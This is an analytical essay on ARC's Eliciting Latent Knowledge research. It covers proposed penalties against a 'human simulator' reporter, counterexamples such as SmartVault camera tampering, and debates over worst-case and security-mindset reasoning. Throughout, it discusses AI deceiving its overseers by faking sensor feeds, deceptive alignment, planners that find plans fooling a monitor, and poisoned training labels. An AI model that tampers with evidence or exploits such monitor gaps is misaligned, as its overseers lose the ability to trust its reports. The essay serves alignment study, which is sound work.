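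Suppose someone asks whether a certain kind of object is at a certain place and time. The translator has a table with the exact pattern of cells for every kind of object. It looks for that object's pattern in each of the predictor's possible histories and adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain it. The human simulator takes only the block counts from those histories and works out what people would conclude from the counts.

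Each object is a pattern of cells, so the honest answer is unambiguous. The translator's table has to record every cell in each pattern, so as the objects get larger, its length and the time it takes to look for a pattern both grow in proportion to the number of cells. Christiano and colleagues assume that people's observations become coarser as the objects grow, and argue that the complexity and running time of human inference grow more slowly than the number of cells. With large enough objects, the translator could be both more complex and slower than the human simulator, while the predictor's rules would still fit in a few lines.

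This one example can therefore defeat the penalties on complexity, computation time and working with many predictors. It is more convincing than just asserting that such a predictor is possible, but a builder could still question parts of it.

A large pattern doesn't always need a long description. A thousand copies of the same small part take much less space to describe than a thousand unrelated parts. The breaker therefore needs objects whose patterns are both large and hard to compress.

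The translator might not have to store the patterns. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a reporter could contain a few facts about a concept and search the predictor for something that fits them. If the predictor thinks in terms of quarks, the reporter might look for a rare arrangement of quarks that occurs in the earth's mantle and is hard and sparkly. They think this could help precisely when the predictor is very simple. But the search has to be set up so that it can't find the human simulator instead, and they aren't sure this is possible.

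Besides the rules, the predictor needs information about which starting arrangements of cells are likely, including arrangements that make up people. This includes all the information it has about human psychology, so the predictor's full description may be quite long.

Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the penalty work, though they admit that the question "isn't completely settled". Both reporters contain full information about how people answer questions, so both save the same number of bits in describing the human part of the predictor. The translator therefore has to make up for its extra complexity by saving more bits on the rest of the predictor.

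### Starting with a small predictor

If a penalty favors honesty when the predictor is simple, perhaps the builder should start with a simple predictor. Some contest entrants proposed training a series of predictors, each a little more complex than the last, and penalizing only the changes from one reporter to the next. The first reporter would be honest because a simple predictor is easy to translate. Later reporters would stay honest because slightly updating the translation would incur a smaller penalty than switching to a human simulator.

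In the earlier invented example, going from *k* = 99 to *k* = 101 would add 2 × 10⁷ units to the translator, while switching to a human simulator would require about 10⁹. The builder could therefore pass the old crossover point without trouble.

The Alignment Research Center replies with another example from the Game of Life. A predictor might at first reason only about gliders, small patterns that move diagonally, and later also simulate individual cells. It could introduce the second method gradually, giving it only a little weight in the forecast at first. But the translator needs a complete dictionary for the new method as soon as it has to translate any of it, and a human simulator for that part may be easier to add than the dictionary.

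The predictor might have its own way of translating between gliders and cells, which the reporter could use. The breaker assumes that it doesn't, because the predictor could improve its forecasts more by spending the same resources on the new method.

This counterexample works only if translation becomes much harder in a single step. With the invented figures, *k* would have to rise by more than 100 in that step. A predictor that reached a much higher *k* through small steps would not be a problem for this proposal.

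### Penalizing inconsistent answers

ARC's report also considers checking whether a reporter's answers make sense together. A human simulator might give a believable answer to each question, but its answers might form a strange pattern across many questions.

In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a plan repeatedly accesses one location in a computer's memory, which can corrupt nearby data and help disable the camera. The predictor accounts for this and assigns a 49 percent chance to tampering and a 1 percent chance to the vault stopping the thief, so it predicts that the diamond will look safe about half the time. People notice the memory access but don't understand it, and think that tampering and a successful defense each have a 1 percent chance.

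The human simulator has to explain all those safe-looking diamonds using human beliefs. It attributes about half of them to tampering and half to a successful defense, and almost never reports both. Across many plans, its answers make the two events look mutually exclusive. There is no reason to expect this pattern from the translator, so the builder can penalize reporters that show it.

A bad reporter could adjust its answers to hide the pattern, but first it would have to find out where people's expectations are wrong. Running the whole predictor many times to find these errors might take longer than translating honestly. The breaker supposes instead that a medium-sized model can find them. In the illustration, this model is twice as large as the human's net, while the predictor is 10¹² times as large as the human's net.

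A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's contest rules objected that such a small model would probably find only a small fraction of the errors. Another replied that the largest errors, which people would find most suspicious, should also be the easiest for it to find. Neither had a calculation to settle the question. Christiano and colleagues describe their general argument against consistency checks as "very far from watertight".

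The factor of 10¹² matters a lot here. Suppose cheating takes a hundred runs of the medium-sized model, and translation takes about as long as one pass through the predictor. Cheating would then take as long as one pass through a net 200 times the size of the human's. If the predictor were only 50 times the size of the human's net, honest translation would be faster.

### Which counterexamples need an unlimited quantity

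Five of the nine features in the Alignment Research Center's contest rules include a mismatch, size or gap that can be arbitrarily large. A counterexample to a given penalty needs only a predictor of some finite size, but the breaker doesn't have to calculate that size because the rules allow as large a predictor as necessary. The builder also can't win just by moving the crossover point, because the breaker can choose a larger predictor.

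| Proposal | What the breaker needs | Does it need a quantity with no fixed limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalize complexity | Translating costs more than simulating a human | Yes, unless the reporter can borrow the predictor's model of people |
| Penalize computation time | A slow translation and fairly easy training puzzles | Yes for the slow translation, no for the easy puzzles |
| Penalize late results | People's beliefs are sometimes predictable before the truth | No |
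| Penalize working with many predictors | A predictor that is short to describe and long to translate | Yes |
| Train a series of reporters | A sudden, large increase in the cost of translation | No, but the increase must exceed the cost of adding a simulator |
| Penalize inconsistency | A predictor much larger than the model used for cheating | Yes |

A "yes" in the table means the breaker relies on having no limit to defeat every version of the penalty. With a limit, the counterexample may still defeat a particular version, but the breaker has to show that the crossover point lies below the limit. To show that the penalty fails in practice, someone would also have to show that trained networks pass that point.

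The counterexample about late results doesn't depend on comparing sizes in the same way. To dismiss it as unrealistic, a builder has to show that the shortcut would rarely save time in training, or that gradient descent wouldn't find it. Limiting the predictor's size also doesn't stop a reporter from reusing the predictor's model of people.

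## Why ARC tests proposals against the worst case

Most of these counterexamples depend on a crossover point, and nobody has measured whether trained networks are past it, but ARC rejects the proposals anyway. In *My research methodology*, Christiano reasons the same way about training an AI with human ratings. He thinks such an AI will probably fake the video eventually, though this is far from certain and might take a long time. He still concludes that human ratings can't handle the worst plausible situation, and keeps looking for an algorithm that can.

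### Little warning

Christiano and colleagues fear that a method that works for human-level AI will fail soon afterwards, before anyone has time to develop a replacement. They are especially worried about methods that work only while the AI can't outsmart people. The faster AI improves, the less time there is to notice the problem and respond.

In the SmartVault, a human simulator would fail only once the search found tampering that people can't see. The owner's tests wouldn't reveal the failure, because the same tampering would fool the people who grade them.

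The best objection is that we may not need a method that works forever. According to Christiano and colleagues, people who are optimistic about alignment seem to have two hopes. One is that ELK will be easy even for very intelligent AIs, perhaps because the baseline works. The other is that people can get by with weaker AIs, whose work they can break down into pieces they understand, until those AIs help solve alignment.

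Christiano has some sympathy with the second hope. In the comments on *My research methodology*, he told a more pessimistic commenter that he thought "winging it" was much more likely to work until early AI systems had completely changed the situation. So his argument for worst-case research doesn't depend on ordinary methods failing.

Christiano and colleagues reply that with a worst-case solution, we would not have to rely on hope. They also think the search for one is useful even if it fails. Researchers can use a clear account of where a method could break to decide what to measure in experiments and how far to trust methods that divide a task into pieces.

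The fear of a sudden breakdown is a good reason to look for counterexamples, but a weaker reason to reject a proposal because of one. If one penalty fails on networks slightly larger than today's, and another fails only on a predictor that simulates the Game of Life, both fail the strict standard, but the fear is mostly a reason to worry about the first.

### Assuming little about future models

ARC treats the two penalties alike because it doesn't want to rely on assumptions about what future networks will be like. Christiano writes in *My research methodology* that most techniques for avoiding dangerous AI behavior depend on detailed facts about what networks learn, how they generalize and how they change as they grow. He would like a method that works however those facts turn out. Such a method would have a good chance of working even if its designers were wrong about what future AI looks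 like or how quickly it arrives.

But no method can avoid empirical facts entirely, and Christiano doesn't expect one to. He thinks most schemes will depend on quantities that experiments have to estimate. For example, it matters a great deal whether safe training takes 1.01 or 101 times as much computation as ordinary training. He would be thrilled if a scheme depended on clearly defined quantities that people could measure.

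The complexity penalty seems to be such a scheme. The penalty favored honesty whenever the mismatch factor *k* was below 100 in the earlier invented example. If a scheme may depend on a measured cost, it is not obvious why it can't depend on a measured *k*.

One of Christiano's examples suggests why ARC tests proposals against the worst case. A scheme might require models to be able to do a certain task, and if the models of 2021 could do it, later models probably can too. But *k* might be 20 in one network and 500 in its successor, so a reassuring measurement of *k* could soon be out of date.

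That justifies being careful with measurements of *k*, but not ignoring them. If researchers found that *k* barely changed as networks became a thousand times larger, the builder would have a much stronger case. Christiano wants to know how the cost of safe training changes with scale, and researchers could study *k* in the same way.

### Paper before experiments

Christiano and colleagues say they can test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement and test one. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice. In 2021 they also thought models were too weak for experiments on some of the problems that worried them. They feared that these problems would become urgent soon after the experiments became straightforward.

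Many machine learning researchers have told ARC that theoretical work on alignment lacks good feedback. ARC shares much of this concern, but thinks the builder-breaker game provides enough feedback because a player can always ask for more detail. If a player can't make an idea more precise, the idea has failed. Cryptographers worked in a similar way before they had formal definitions of secrecy.

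A commenter on *My research methodology* doubted that this makes the problem any easier. One failure story is enough to reject an algorithm, but accepting one means ruling out every plausible failure story, which probably requires understanding how the algorithm behaves after all. The commenter also worried that solutions that work in toy cases would fail in practice.

Christiano replied that researchers can move quickly until they reach an algorithm for which failure stories are hard to find, and that they were a long way from that point. He suspected such an algorithm would have the right basic shape, but it was an open question how close it would be to one that worked.

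Finding a failure on paper can also take years. One example from the same discussion is iterated amplification, a proposal to train AI assistants that help people judge answers by breaking hard questions into easier ones. Rohin Shah recalled that around 2016 people were already asking how this could work for translation if the people involved knew only one of the languages. A person can't judge a translation by breaking it into smaller questions if they can't learn the other language from any of the smaller questions.

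The example was easy to state, but Christiano took years to decide how much it mattered. He remembered discussing it in about 2016. Until mid-2017 he still thought that something like iterated amplification might work without too many big changes, and by early 2018 he thought it needed fundamentally new ingredients. He said his views changed slowly in large part because he spent some of this time on applied work. Even in 2021 he didn't think anyone had written up a very clean argument that the approach must fail.

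Christiano wants people to do theoretical and empirical work at the same time, because he gives about a 50 percent chance that no big theoretical insights are coming and only empirical work matters. Even if theory produces a really good algorithm, he expects the applied work to take far more effort than the theory did.

A reader of the Alignment Research Center's announcement suggested studying ELK in AlphaZero, a program that plays Go better than any human. ARC welcomed the idea, replying that its report was mostly about what to do if the baseline fails and that it would be great to check whether it actually does.

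Such checks matter because ARC can also reject a good proposal quickly. A builder may drop a penalty because it fails on an imaginary predictor, without learning that it would have worked on every network anyone would train.

### Simple models and messy ones

Many people are skeptical of Christiano's failure stories because the networks in them do things like simulate physics at a low level or make deductions from a list of axioms. Christiano agrees that networks will not learn to do this in practice. He answers in *My research methodology* that the simple stories are still informative about complicated networks.

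He expects a powerful network to be complicated, but thinks many of its steps will resemble simple ones, such as making a logical deduction or updating a belief on new evidence. A method that can't handle these steps alone probably can't handle a network that combines them with many others. He had also never seen an alignment scheme that needed complexity to work. If a method works on simple models but fails on complicated ones, he can find that out later by trying harder cases.

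He doubts that complexity will help because a bigger, messier network is more likely to have *some* piece with any property we want, but less likely to have that property in *every* piece. For example, suppose a network has 50 independent pieces. If each piece has a 10 percent chance of being easy to understand, there is a 99.5 percent chance that at least one is. If each has a 90 percent chance, there is only a 0.5 percent chance that all 50 are.

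So we need to know whether an honest reporter needs all of the pieces or only some. A network might represent the same fact in several ways, and a translator needs only one. Suppose a messy predictor represents the diamond's location in three ways, with mismatch factors of 1,000, 1,000 and 20. With the earlier invented figures, translating the easiest one has a complexity of 2 × 10⁸ units, which is less than the human simulator's 10⁹, so the complexity penalty would favor the translator. The penalty would fail on a simple Bayes net with only one representation and a factor of 1,000, because the translator's complexity would be 10¹⁰.

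Redundancy can also help the human simulator. A network that predicts people may contain several models of what they believe, and a reporter could use whichever is easiest. The easiest representation of the diamond may also be wrong, such as a rough rule that a diamond on camera means a diamond in the room, which works well until somebody hacks the camera. For redundancy to help an honest reporter, the network must have an easily translated representation that stays correct under tampering. This condition is stronger than having one readable piece somewhere, but much weaker than being able to read every piece.

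Christiano and colleagues themselves propose penalizing reporters that work with many predictors, a method that works better when the predictor is complex. In a footnote, they call it "not surprising" that the method breaks down for simple predictors, because a translator can't do much to shorten a description that is already short.

Christiano wrote his post earlier in 2021, so he may well have been right that no such scheme existed then. But this penalty makes it hard to argue in general that a method that fails on simple models will also fail on complicated ones. The Game of Life counterexample is weak evidence about a network whose shortest description is very long.

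Another possible advantage of trained networks over the breaker's Bayes nets is that they might learn concepts similar to ours, because they learn from a world full of objects that people have names for. In the discussion below its announcement, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) agreed that this would help. ARC hopes that its penalties would easily pick out the direct translator if there are simple ways to interpret what a network knows.

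A network's simplicity doesn't determine whether its concepts are familiar. The Game of Life predictor is very simple, but its concepts are nothing like ours. A trained network could be enormous and still have a fairly ordinary concept of a diamond. Christiano's argument is about complexity, so it doesn't rule out a method that relies on familiar concepts.

Christiano and colleagues consider it plausible that AIs will think in familiar ways, but don't think anyone knows enough to be confident. They also say it would be weird for a reporter that works on realistic predictors to fail on a Bayes net, because nothing about a Bayes net forces a reporter to lie. An honest reporter does exist for their test case, but training also has to select it over the human simulator, and a penalty that favors the honest reporter for one predictor can favor the simulator for another.

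As far as ARC could tell, the other kinds of predictor it tried made no important difference. But these cases were all simple, so they don't show whether redundancy or familiar concepts would help. Christiano's argument is a good reason to try a method on simple cases first, but a much weaker reason to abandon a method that fails on them, particularly if its designer can name something that real networks have and the test case lacks.

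### Tampering that leaves no trace

The assumption that tampering can stay hidden forever has a similar problem. Christiano valued such cases for being clean, though he found them pretty unrealistic. But a clean case may leave out the facts that would have let the builder win.

Commenters on the Alignment Research Center's announcement discussed a box that feeds the camera a simulated room, and one pointed out that something might remove the box. A predictor that accounts for the box should therefore assign some small probability to the camera suddenly showing a very different scene. It would have no basis for doing so if the diamond were safe, so this difference in its predictions might reveal the tampering.

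The breaker can respond by having another AI guard the box, so that the chance of anything removing it is negligible. The commenter still saw a way to detect the trick. Just before the tampering, the vault's AI must have been able to control what the camera shows, so it could have made the camera show bizarre images forever with a similar number of actions. People would notice those images, so they might learn to be suspicious of any situation from which the AI could easily produce them.

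Christiano agreed that a plan like this would exist, barring new counterexamples, but wasn't sure it would help. If the AI could produce bizarre images from every situation, the test would flag everything.

Realistic details can also help the builder. Christiano was much more optimistic about cases where the AI has a second AI do the tampering. The predictor then has to reason about what the second AI believes, and a reporter might be able to use that reasoning to find out what is going on.

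He described a family of proposals that look for similarities between tampering people can detect and tampering they can't. He didn't currently believe that these could work, at least in the worst case, but was "not at all confident". The contest rules let the breaker assume that no such similarity exists, so these proposals fail no matter how well they would detect the tampering that real AIs are likely to attempt.

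If more realistic counterexamples exist, as Christiano believed, using the clean one saves time and loses little. But finding out whether a particular proposal would fail in practice requires constructing a realistic counterexample to it, because the clean one may defeat the proposal only by assuming that the evidence it relies on is absent.

### Ranking proposals by how much they help

One participant in the ELK contest later posted a review of the report below the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) announcement. The participant found it strange that a single counterexample was enough to reject a proposal, and thought it more natural to rank proposals by how much they reduce the chance of misaligned AI. For example, ARC might say that a certain penalty makes training about 2 percent more likely to find the direct translator. The participant also asked what ARC would do if it expected human-level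 AI within two years and still had no worst-case solution.

Estimating that 2 percent would require knowing how often training produces each kind of predictor and how often the penalty changes the outcome. The game between builder and breaker doesn't provide either number. ARC had already acknowledged this limit when a reader asked how much its penalties would help in practice, replying that its method was not "very well-equipped" to answer most such questions. It said that once it gave up on the worst case, it would want to reason in a messier way and rely much more on experiments. It thought its current work would help mainly by suggesting algorithms to try and difficulties to watch for.

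The same reply explained why penalties that fail in the worst case are still worth combining. Training a reporter may take far less computation than training the predictor, so people could train many reporters and take seriously any that mentions tampering. This works only if training doesn't reward reporters for giving alarming answers. Otherwise, whatever the plan, at least one reporter would flag it.

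The benefit of using several reporters depends on whether they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three reporters has a 50 percent chance of missing a particular hack. The chance that all three miss it is 12.5 percent if their failures are independent, but still 50 percent if they all fail under the same conditions.

Here the breaker's work does help rank proposals. The Game of Life example defeats three penalties, so reporters trained with them might all fail together. The penalty on late results fails for a different reason. Someone with only two years to prepare could use this to choose a more varied set of reporters, then run experiments to find out how often they fail together.

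## Security mindset and whether training acts as an adversary

People who build secure software also reject a design because of one imagined failure, even a very unlikely one. The security expert Bruce Schneier called this the security mindset. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has argued that AI safety needs it too. If he is right, ARC's strict standard is ordinary good practice in a dangerous field. Critics answer that gradient descent is not an attacker like the ones security engineers face.

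### An argument with few assumptions

MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) is a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky in which Coral, a security professional, explains her work to Amber, a philanthropist. Coral starts by pointing out that a program that reads one kilobyte of input can receive about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them, or one in 10²³⁰⁰, make it misbehave, trying a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program might.

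Amber takes this to mean that the difficulty comes from having a clever enemy. Coral says that is almost right, but the optimization matters more than the enemy. Any process that systematically selects for strange outcomes can break a system that chance would never break.

She then compares two ways of protecting a file of passwords. A programmer with what she calls ordinary paranoia imagines somebody reading the file, so he encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere on the disk. But an attacker who can read the file can probably read the key too, and for the same reason seven hidden keys are hardly better than two. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that nobody can feasibly unscramble. When a user types a password, the computer scrambles it and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who reads the file still can't log in, so the design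 doesn't depend on keeping the file secret.

Coral trusts the second design because its safety follows from a short argument with few assumptions. The first is safe only if its designer has thought of every attack.

Yudkowsky applies this to AI in the same dialogue. When someone told him that an AI was unlikely to improve itself very quickly overnight, he replied that designers shouldn't have to guess the speed, and that their code should "just never hurt you regardless of the true value of that background parameter". The mismatch factor *k* is a background parameter of this kind. If a complexity penalty works only when *k* is below 100, its designer has to guess whether *k* is below 100.

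The dialogue also gives a reason to take improbable failures seriously. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, treat any bug that could crash the system as a critical hole, even if nobody knows how to steal data with it. A crash means that some piece of code doesn't work the way they believed, so they can't be sure what else it might do. Similarly, a builder in ELK might believe that a dictionary between two sets of concepts is always shorter than a model of a human. The breaker's example of a Bayes-net predictor refutes that belief, however rare such predictors are.

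The builder may still be able to fall back on a narrower belief that is true. Coral suggests writing down the plain factual assumptions behind a system's security, such as "every password has at least 50 bits of entropy" and "no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses". Fifty bits means about 10¹⁵ equally likely passwords, so a trillion guesses would succeed less than once in a thousand attacks. The limit on guesses depends on smaller assumptions, each of which someone could check: the system allows one guess per second on each connection, the attack lasts less than a month, and the attacker has fewer than 300,000 connections. Together these allow about 0.8 trillion guesses.

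Yudkowsky would like an argument of this kind for AI, and his sketch of one includes a premise about training. In the sketch, he grants that some weight settings would make a network work out how to kill its programmers. He then states that gradient descent on a particular loss function will reach only networks with certain properties, and that no network with those properties is dangerous in this way. He admits that the sketch is still too loose. But under ARC's strict standard, a builder could not use even a precise version of this premise to exclude a predictor. The standard is therefore stricter on this point than the sketch by Yudkowsky, who is the best-known advocate of security mindset in AI.

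Relying on many such premises is risky. In the follow-up dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Amber proposes to assume that anything that would doom her project is false, and Coral warns her that unlikely assumptions build up very fast. Even likely assumptions add up. If an argument needs five independent premises and each has a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 59 percent.

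### The cryptographer's eavesdropper

One can also assume the worst without thinking it likely. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, gives the example of public key cryptography. Its inventors asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message between them. They knew that usually nobody is listening, but the assumption was simple and convenient. A method that defeats this eavesdropper also defeats anyone who intercepts less. If no such method existed, they would have learned that people need some other way to stop others from reading their messages.

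This is close to ARC's wish for a method that doesn't depend on how networks turn out. However, an eavesdropper who reads everything knows whatever a weaker one knows, so a cryptographer who defeats the first also defeats the second. ELK seems to lack this kind of ordering. A strategy that works on a Bayes net could fail on a messy network, and one of ARC's penalties works better on complicated predictors than on simple ones. Solving an extreme test case therefore doesn't guarantee a solution to the realistic cases. Only a strategy that works on every possible predictor would guarantee that, and the breaker can try only a few predictors.

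Cryptographers have a related problem, since a security proof covers only the attacks that its model of the attacker includes. In the discussion of *My research methodology*, Wei Dai, who has worked in cryptography, asked Christiano why the comparison with cryptography didn't make him much more pessimistic about alignment. Dai also asked what Christiano would do if nobody could be very confident that the definitions, assumptions and proofs were correct.

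Christiano wasn't sure, and said he might become more pessimistic after going through concrete cases where people's analyses had been subtly wrong. But in his experience, theorists can usually describe possible attacks on a practical system quite easily, and the system stays vulnerable because people don't care enough about security to fix it. Dai had linked an article about some practical systems, and Christiano strongly expected that people had described possible attacks on them before anyone built them. He thought that even he, a layperson with a theoretical background, could describe possible attacks on almost any practical system with a security proof.

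Christiano suggested SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, as a test. Its security proof might have no important weakness, or only one that an expert could find with a lot of effort. Christiano, who had only skimmed the paper containing the proof, guessed that people already knew of an important weakness, and that if they didn't, an interested layperson could find one with moderate effort.

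If his guess is right, it supports the builder-breaker game, because people who look for failures on paper tend to find the ones that matter. But relying on that analysis alone would be risky, because people may trust a proof well beyond the attacks it covers. Before using an alignment method where failure would be catastrophic, Christiano would also want to test it on hostile inputs. He would then change the training procedure in whatever ways seemed worst without violating the safety argument's assumptions, and evaluate the resulting models extensively.

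He disagreed with Dai mostly because he doubted the comparison. Alignment seemed to him to be more about not creating an adversary in the first place, and he didn't know whether that problem behaves like computer security. The post *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* includes a similar rule that designers should never end up facing a superhuman adversary.

### Bad luck is different from an attack

Shlegeris thinks that alignment researchers often run together two reasons for expecting the worst, and he wrote his post after catching himself doing it.

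In one kind of case, something is optimizing against us. Suppose ten smart people check the actions that a misaligned AI proposes. The AI will look for a harmful action that they miss, so we aren't safe just because harmful actions make up a tiny share of all possible actions. He thinks Yudkowsky's attitude is basically right in this kind of case.

In the other kind of case, we are choosing from a collection that happens to contain mostly bad things. His example is Hubinger and colleagues' argument that training has more paths to deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its designers' goals, than to robust alignment. If so, most of the models that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can find are bad, and it will probably find a bad one. But if half of them were good, we would have a 50 percent chance of getting a good one. A bad model can't do anything if nobody ever trains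 it. He writes that "SGD isn't trying to kill you," so with rare bad models "what matters is how common they are, not whether they exist at all".

A serious objection to the strict standard is that the breaker only has to show that a bad predictor could exist, which would be enough if training selected for one.

To estimate how common bad models are, we should look at the models people would actually train rather than at all possible models. A commenter on *My research methodology* pointed out that most possible bridge designs fall down, yet you could reliably win money by betting that new bridges will stay up. Another replied that this depends on somebody knowing how to design a bridge that stands, and that nobody can yet do the same for AI. I think both are right, so the frequency of bad models depends on how much the people training them understand.

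Shlegeris adds several reasons for worst-case thinking. His main point is that each calls for a different reply to the objection that a failure is far-fetched.

| Reason for assuming the worst | Reply to "that's far-fetched" |
|---|---|
| Something is optimizing against us | It would be rare by chance, but the search will find it unless it doesn't exist or is extremely hard to find |
| Most of the available options are bad | It isn't far-fetched, so we should argue about how common it is |
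| We want a very general solution | It may be unlikely, but a method that handles it will probably work whatever the facts are |
| Our work matters most if things go worse than we expect | It is unlikely, but this is where we can make the biggest difference |
| Many unlikely things could each ruin the outcome | It probably won't happen, but we should prevent it along with the others |

The third reply comes with a condition. It works only as long as nobody has shown that the pessimistic assumptions make the problem impossible.

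The fourth reason assumes that the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at both ends and steeply in the middle. A small amount of progress then raises the chance about 25 times as much at 50 percent as at 1 or 99 percent. People who think we will probably be fine should therefore work on scenarios worse than they expect, and people who think we are probably doomed should work on better ones. Coral follows the second half of this advice in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. She sees little point in advising a project whose odds of failure are a million to one, because multiplying its chances by five would still leave odds of 200,000 to one.

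The example for the fifth reason is a terrorist who joins the team labelling an AI's training data and poisons it. Shlegeris doesn't think this is very likely, but guesses that there are 100 scenarios about as plausible. If each had a 1 percent chance and they were independent, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one of them happened. He also repeats researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that people are generally too optimistic about their plans. That is a reason to expect trouble, but it doesn't help in deciding which counterexample to believe.

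A reviewer complained that the post only lists things one might say when challenged and doesn't explain any deep difference between the arguments. This seems fair for the later items, but the first two reasons lead to different calculations. Mary Phuong suggested a useful division of the list into reasons for believing that things will go badly and reasons for working on the cases where they do.

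ARC's reasons mostly belong to the second group. A builder who proves that a counterexample is very improbable hasn't given ARC a reason to stop working on it, but ARC's interest in the counterexample is no reason to expect failure.

### Pope's objection and the replies

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5 percent, went further in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), arguing that intuitions from computer security are a poor guide to machine learning in general.

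Some of his evidence is that trained networks tolerate disturbance. Engineers can swap neighboring layers of a transformer and lose little performance. They can also double a model's size without changing anything else, and training usually still works. By contrast, reordering the steps of a cryptographic protocol usually produces nonsense or a security hole. This part of the argument seems weak to me because it mainly shows that networks survive changes nobody chose in order to break them, just as the program in Coral's calculation would survive random inputs until the end of the universe.

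Pope's argument about success rates is better. A defense that blocks 99 percent of new attacks on a computer system soon blocks almost none, because attackers adapt. Gradient descent won't adapt in this way to defeat an alignment technique that produces an AI with good values 99 percent of the time, and Pope considers such a technique very close to a full solution. He expects people could get most of the remaining 1 percent by training several models and having them check one another.

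Pope accepts that adversaries exist in some parts of the field. Users try to trick chatbots into breaking their rules, and a misaligned AI would itself be an adversary. But an AI that was never trained can't interfere with today's research. Some researchers fear that gradient descent will create a model that manipulates its own training. Pope rejects this, partly because he sees few ways for such a model to influence its training.

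He also doesn't think good values require perfect resistance to attack. Enough pain, hunger or exhaustion could probably make any person act badly. He thinks it matters more whether a person or an AI steers towards or away from such situations.

A commenter replied that security differs from ordinary software engineering because the system is "thinking back", and an AI will certainly think. Pope answered that the laws governing training don't think back, though a misaligned AI would. The commenter accepted this, and also that training isn't trying to trick anyone. They still disagreed about how many combinations of loss function and training data lead to a good AI. The commenter believed that most would not, so people need security mindset to choose the right one *before* they train anything.

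The two sides are closer on this point than they first seem. The commenter's case for caution now depends on good outcomes being rare, which is the second of Shlegeris's reasons, rather than on training being adversarial. Pope can answer that case only with evidence about what training produces. Yudkowsky's short replies don't address this question. He called the post "kinda long", asked for its strongest point, and said that critics should engage with his written arguments rather than an unscripted podcast.

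Pope had also written that security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children with good values. The commenter, who lived with three small children, recommended thinking about childproofing. A parent locks the medicine cabinet because a curious child tries many doors, not because the parent thinks badly of the child.

The two fields also differ in how people find out whether an attack works. Security researchers can usually demonstrate a break. In *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI*, Pope complained that alignment researchers give credit for failures nobody has demonstrated. His example is the "optimization demon", a pattern that exploits flaws in a search process to keep itself going. One researcher built a very artificial case, with only 16 dimensions, in which gradient descent does produce such a pattern. About two and a half years later, someone else raised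 the number of dimensions to 1,000 and got very different results, which weakly suggested that demons become less common as models grow. Even 1,000 dimensions is tiny for a neural network, and people still disagreed about what the results meant.

A clean ELK counterexample could be just as sensitive to one realistic change.

### The SmartVault contains two kinds of selection

The following analysis extends Shlegeris's distinction to ELK, which his post doesn't discuss. In the SmartVault, gradient descent selects the predictor and the reporter, and the planner then selects an action sequence. Only the planner's selection systematically favors cases the reporter gets wrong.

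Training selects the predictor for accurate forecasts and doesn't favor one because a reporter would fail on it. It therefore matters how likely training is to produce a predictor on which the reporter fails.

Training selects the reporter for agreement with people's answers and for low values of any penalties the builder has added. This can favor the wrong reporter even though training isn't an attack. If the data contains labelling errors, for example, training could produce the human simulator nearly every time.

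The planner searches for action sequences whose predicted videos look good and whose outcomes the reporter labels safe. An unsafe plan can pass this test if the reporter mistakenly labels its outcome safe, so each such mistake gives the search another way to succeed, even though the planner has no intent to deceive.

Suppose that one plan in 100,000 fools the reporter. If the planner considers *N* independent plans, the chance that at least one of them fools the reporter is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ᴺ. Suppose also that training has a 1 percent chance of producing a thoroughly bad reporter, such as a human simulator.

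| Plans searched | Chance of meeting a plan that fools the reporter | Chance that training produced a bad reporter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 1% |

If a reporter is right about 99.999 percent of plans, a search over a million plans will almost certainly include at least one it gets wrong. The reporter's error rate doesn't grow, because training finished before the search began.

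The calculation depends on the plans being independent. If the million plans were slight variations on 100 basic ideas, and the variations on each idea either all fooled the reporter or all failed to, the chance would be only 0.1 percent. But a planner that follows a gradient may need far fewer attempts than one that samples at random. Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on AI systems, says in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that "if you can train your model, you can attack your model." An attacker can find a model's mistakes with the same gradient descent that trained it, by adjusting the input instead of the parameters.

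The planner may also find a bad plan without choosing it. In a search over a million plans, we would expect about ten that fool the reporter. If 990 honest plans looked equally good and the planner picked at random among all 1,000, it would choose a bad one only 1 percent of the time. But in *My research methodology*, Christiano describes the more worrying possibility that a faked scene looks much better than any future the AI could really bring about. The planner would then choose the fake whenever it found one.

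This supports part of ARC's worst-case approach. Three of the nine features in ARC's contest rules concern plans with undetectable tampering. If such plans exist and the planner can reach them, their rarity is little protection. Several others concern the predictor, such as its size or the strangeness of its concepts. The planner doesn't choose the predictor, so ARC needs a different reason to insist on the worst case for those features, such as wanting a general solution, as cryptographers do.

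The value of Pope's 99 percent therefore depends on whether it refers to training runs or plans. A technique that gives us a good reporter in 99 percent of training runs may be excellent, but a reporter that is right about 99 percent of plans would be nearly useless as a filter on a large search. To use a success rate from training, we would have to count a run as successful only if the planner can't find the reporter's mistakes.

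Engineers can also turn training into a search without meaning to. Suppose they train 100 reporters, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being a human simulator, and keep the one that lets the vault produce the best-looking results. The chance that at least one is a simulator is 63 percent. A simulator will approve faked scenes that honest reporters reject, so the engineers could easily end up keeping one.

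It would be better to combine the reporters, as ARC suggests, and reject any plan that at least one of them flags. If three reporters were each fooled by one plan in 100,000, and their mistakes were independent, a search over a million independent plans would have about one chance in a billion of finding a plan that fools all three.

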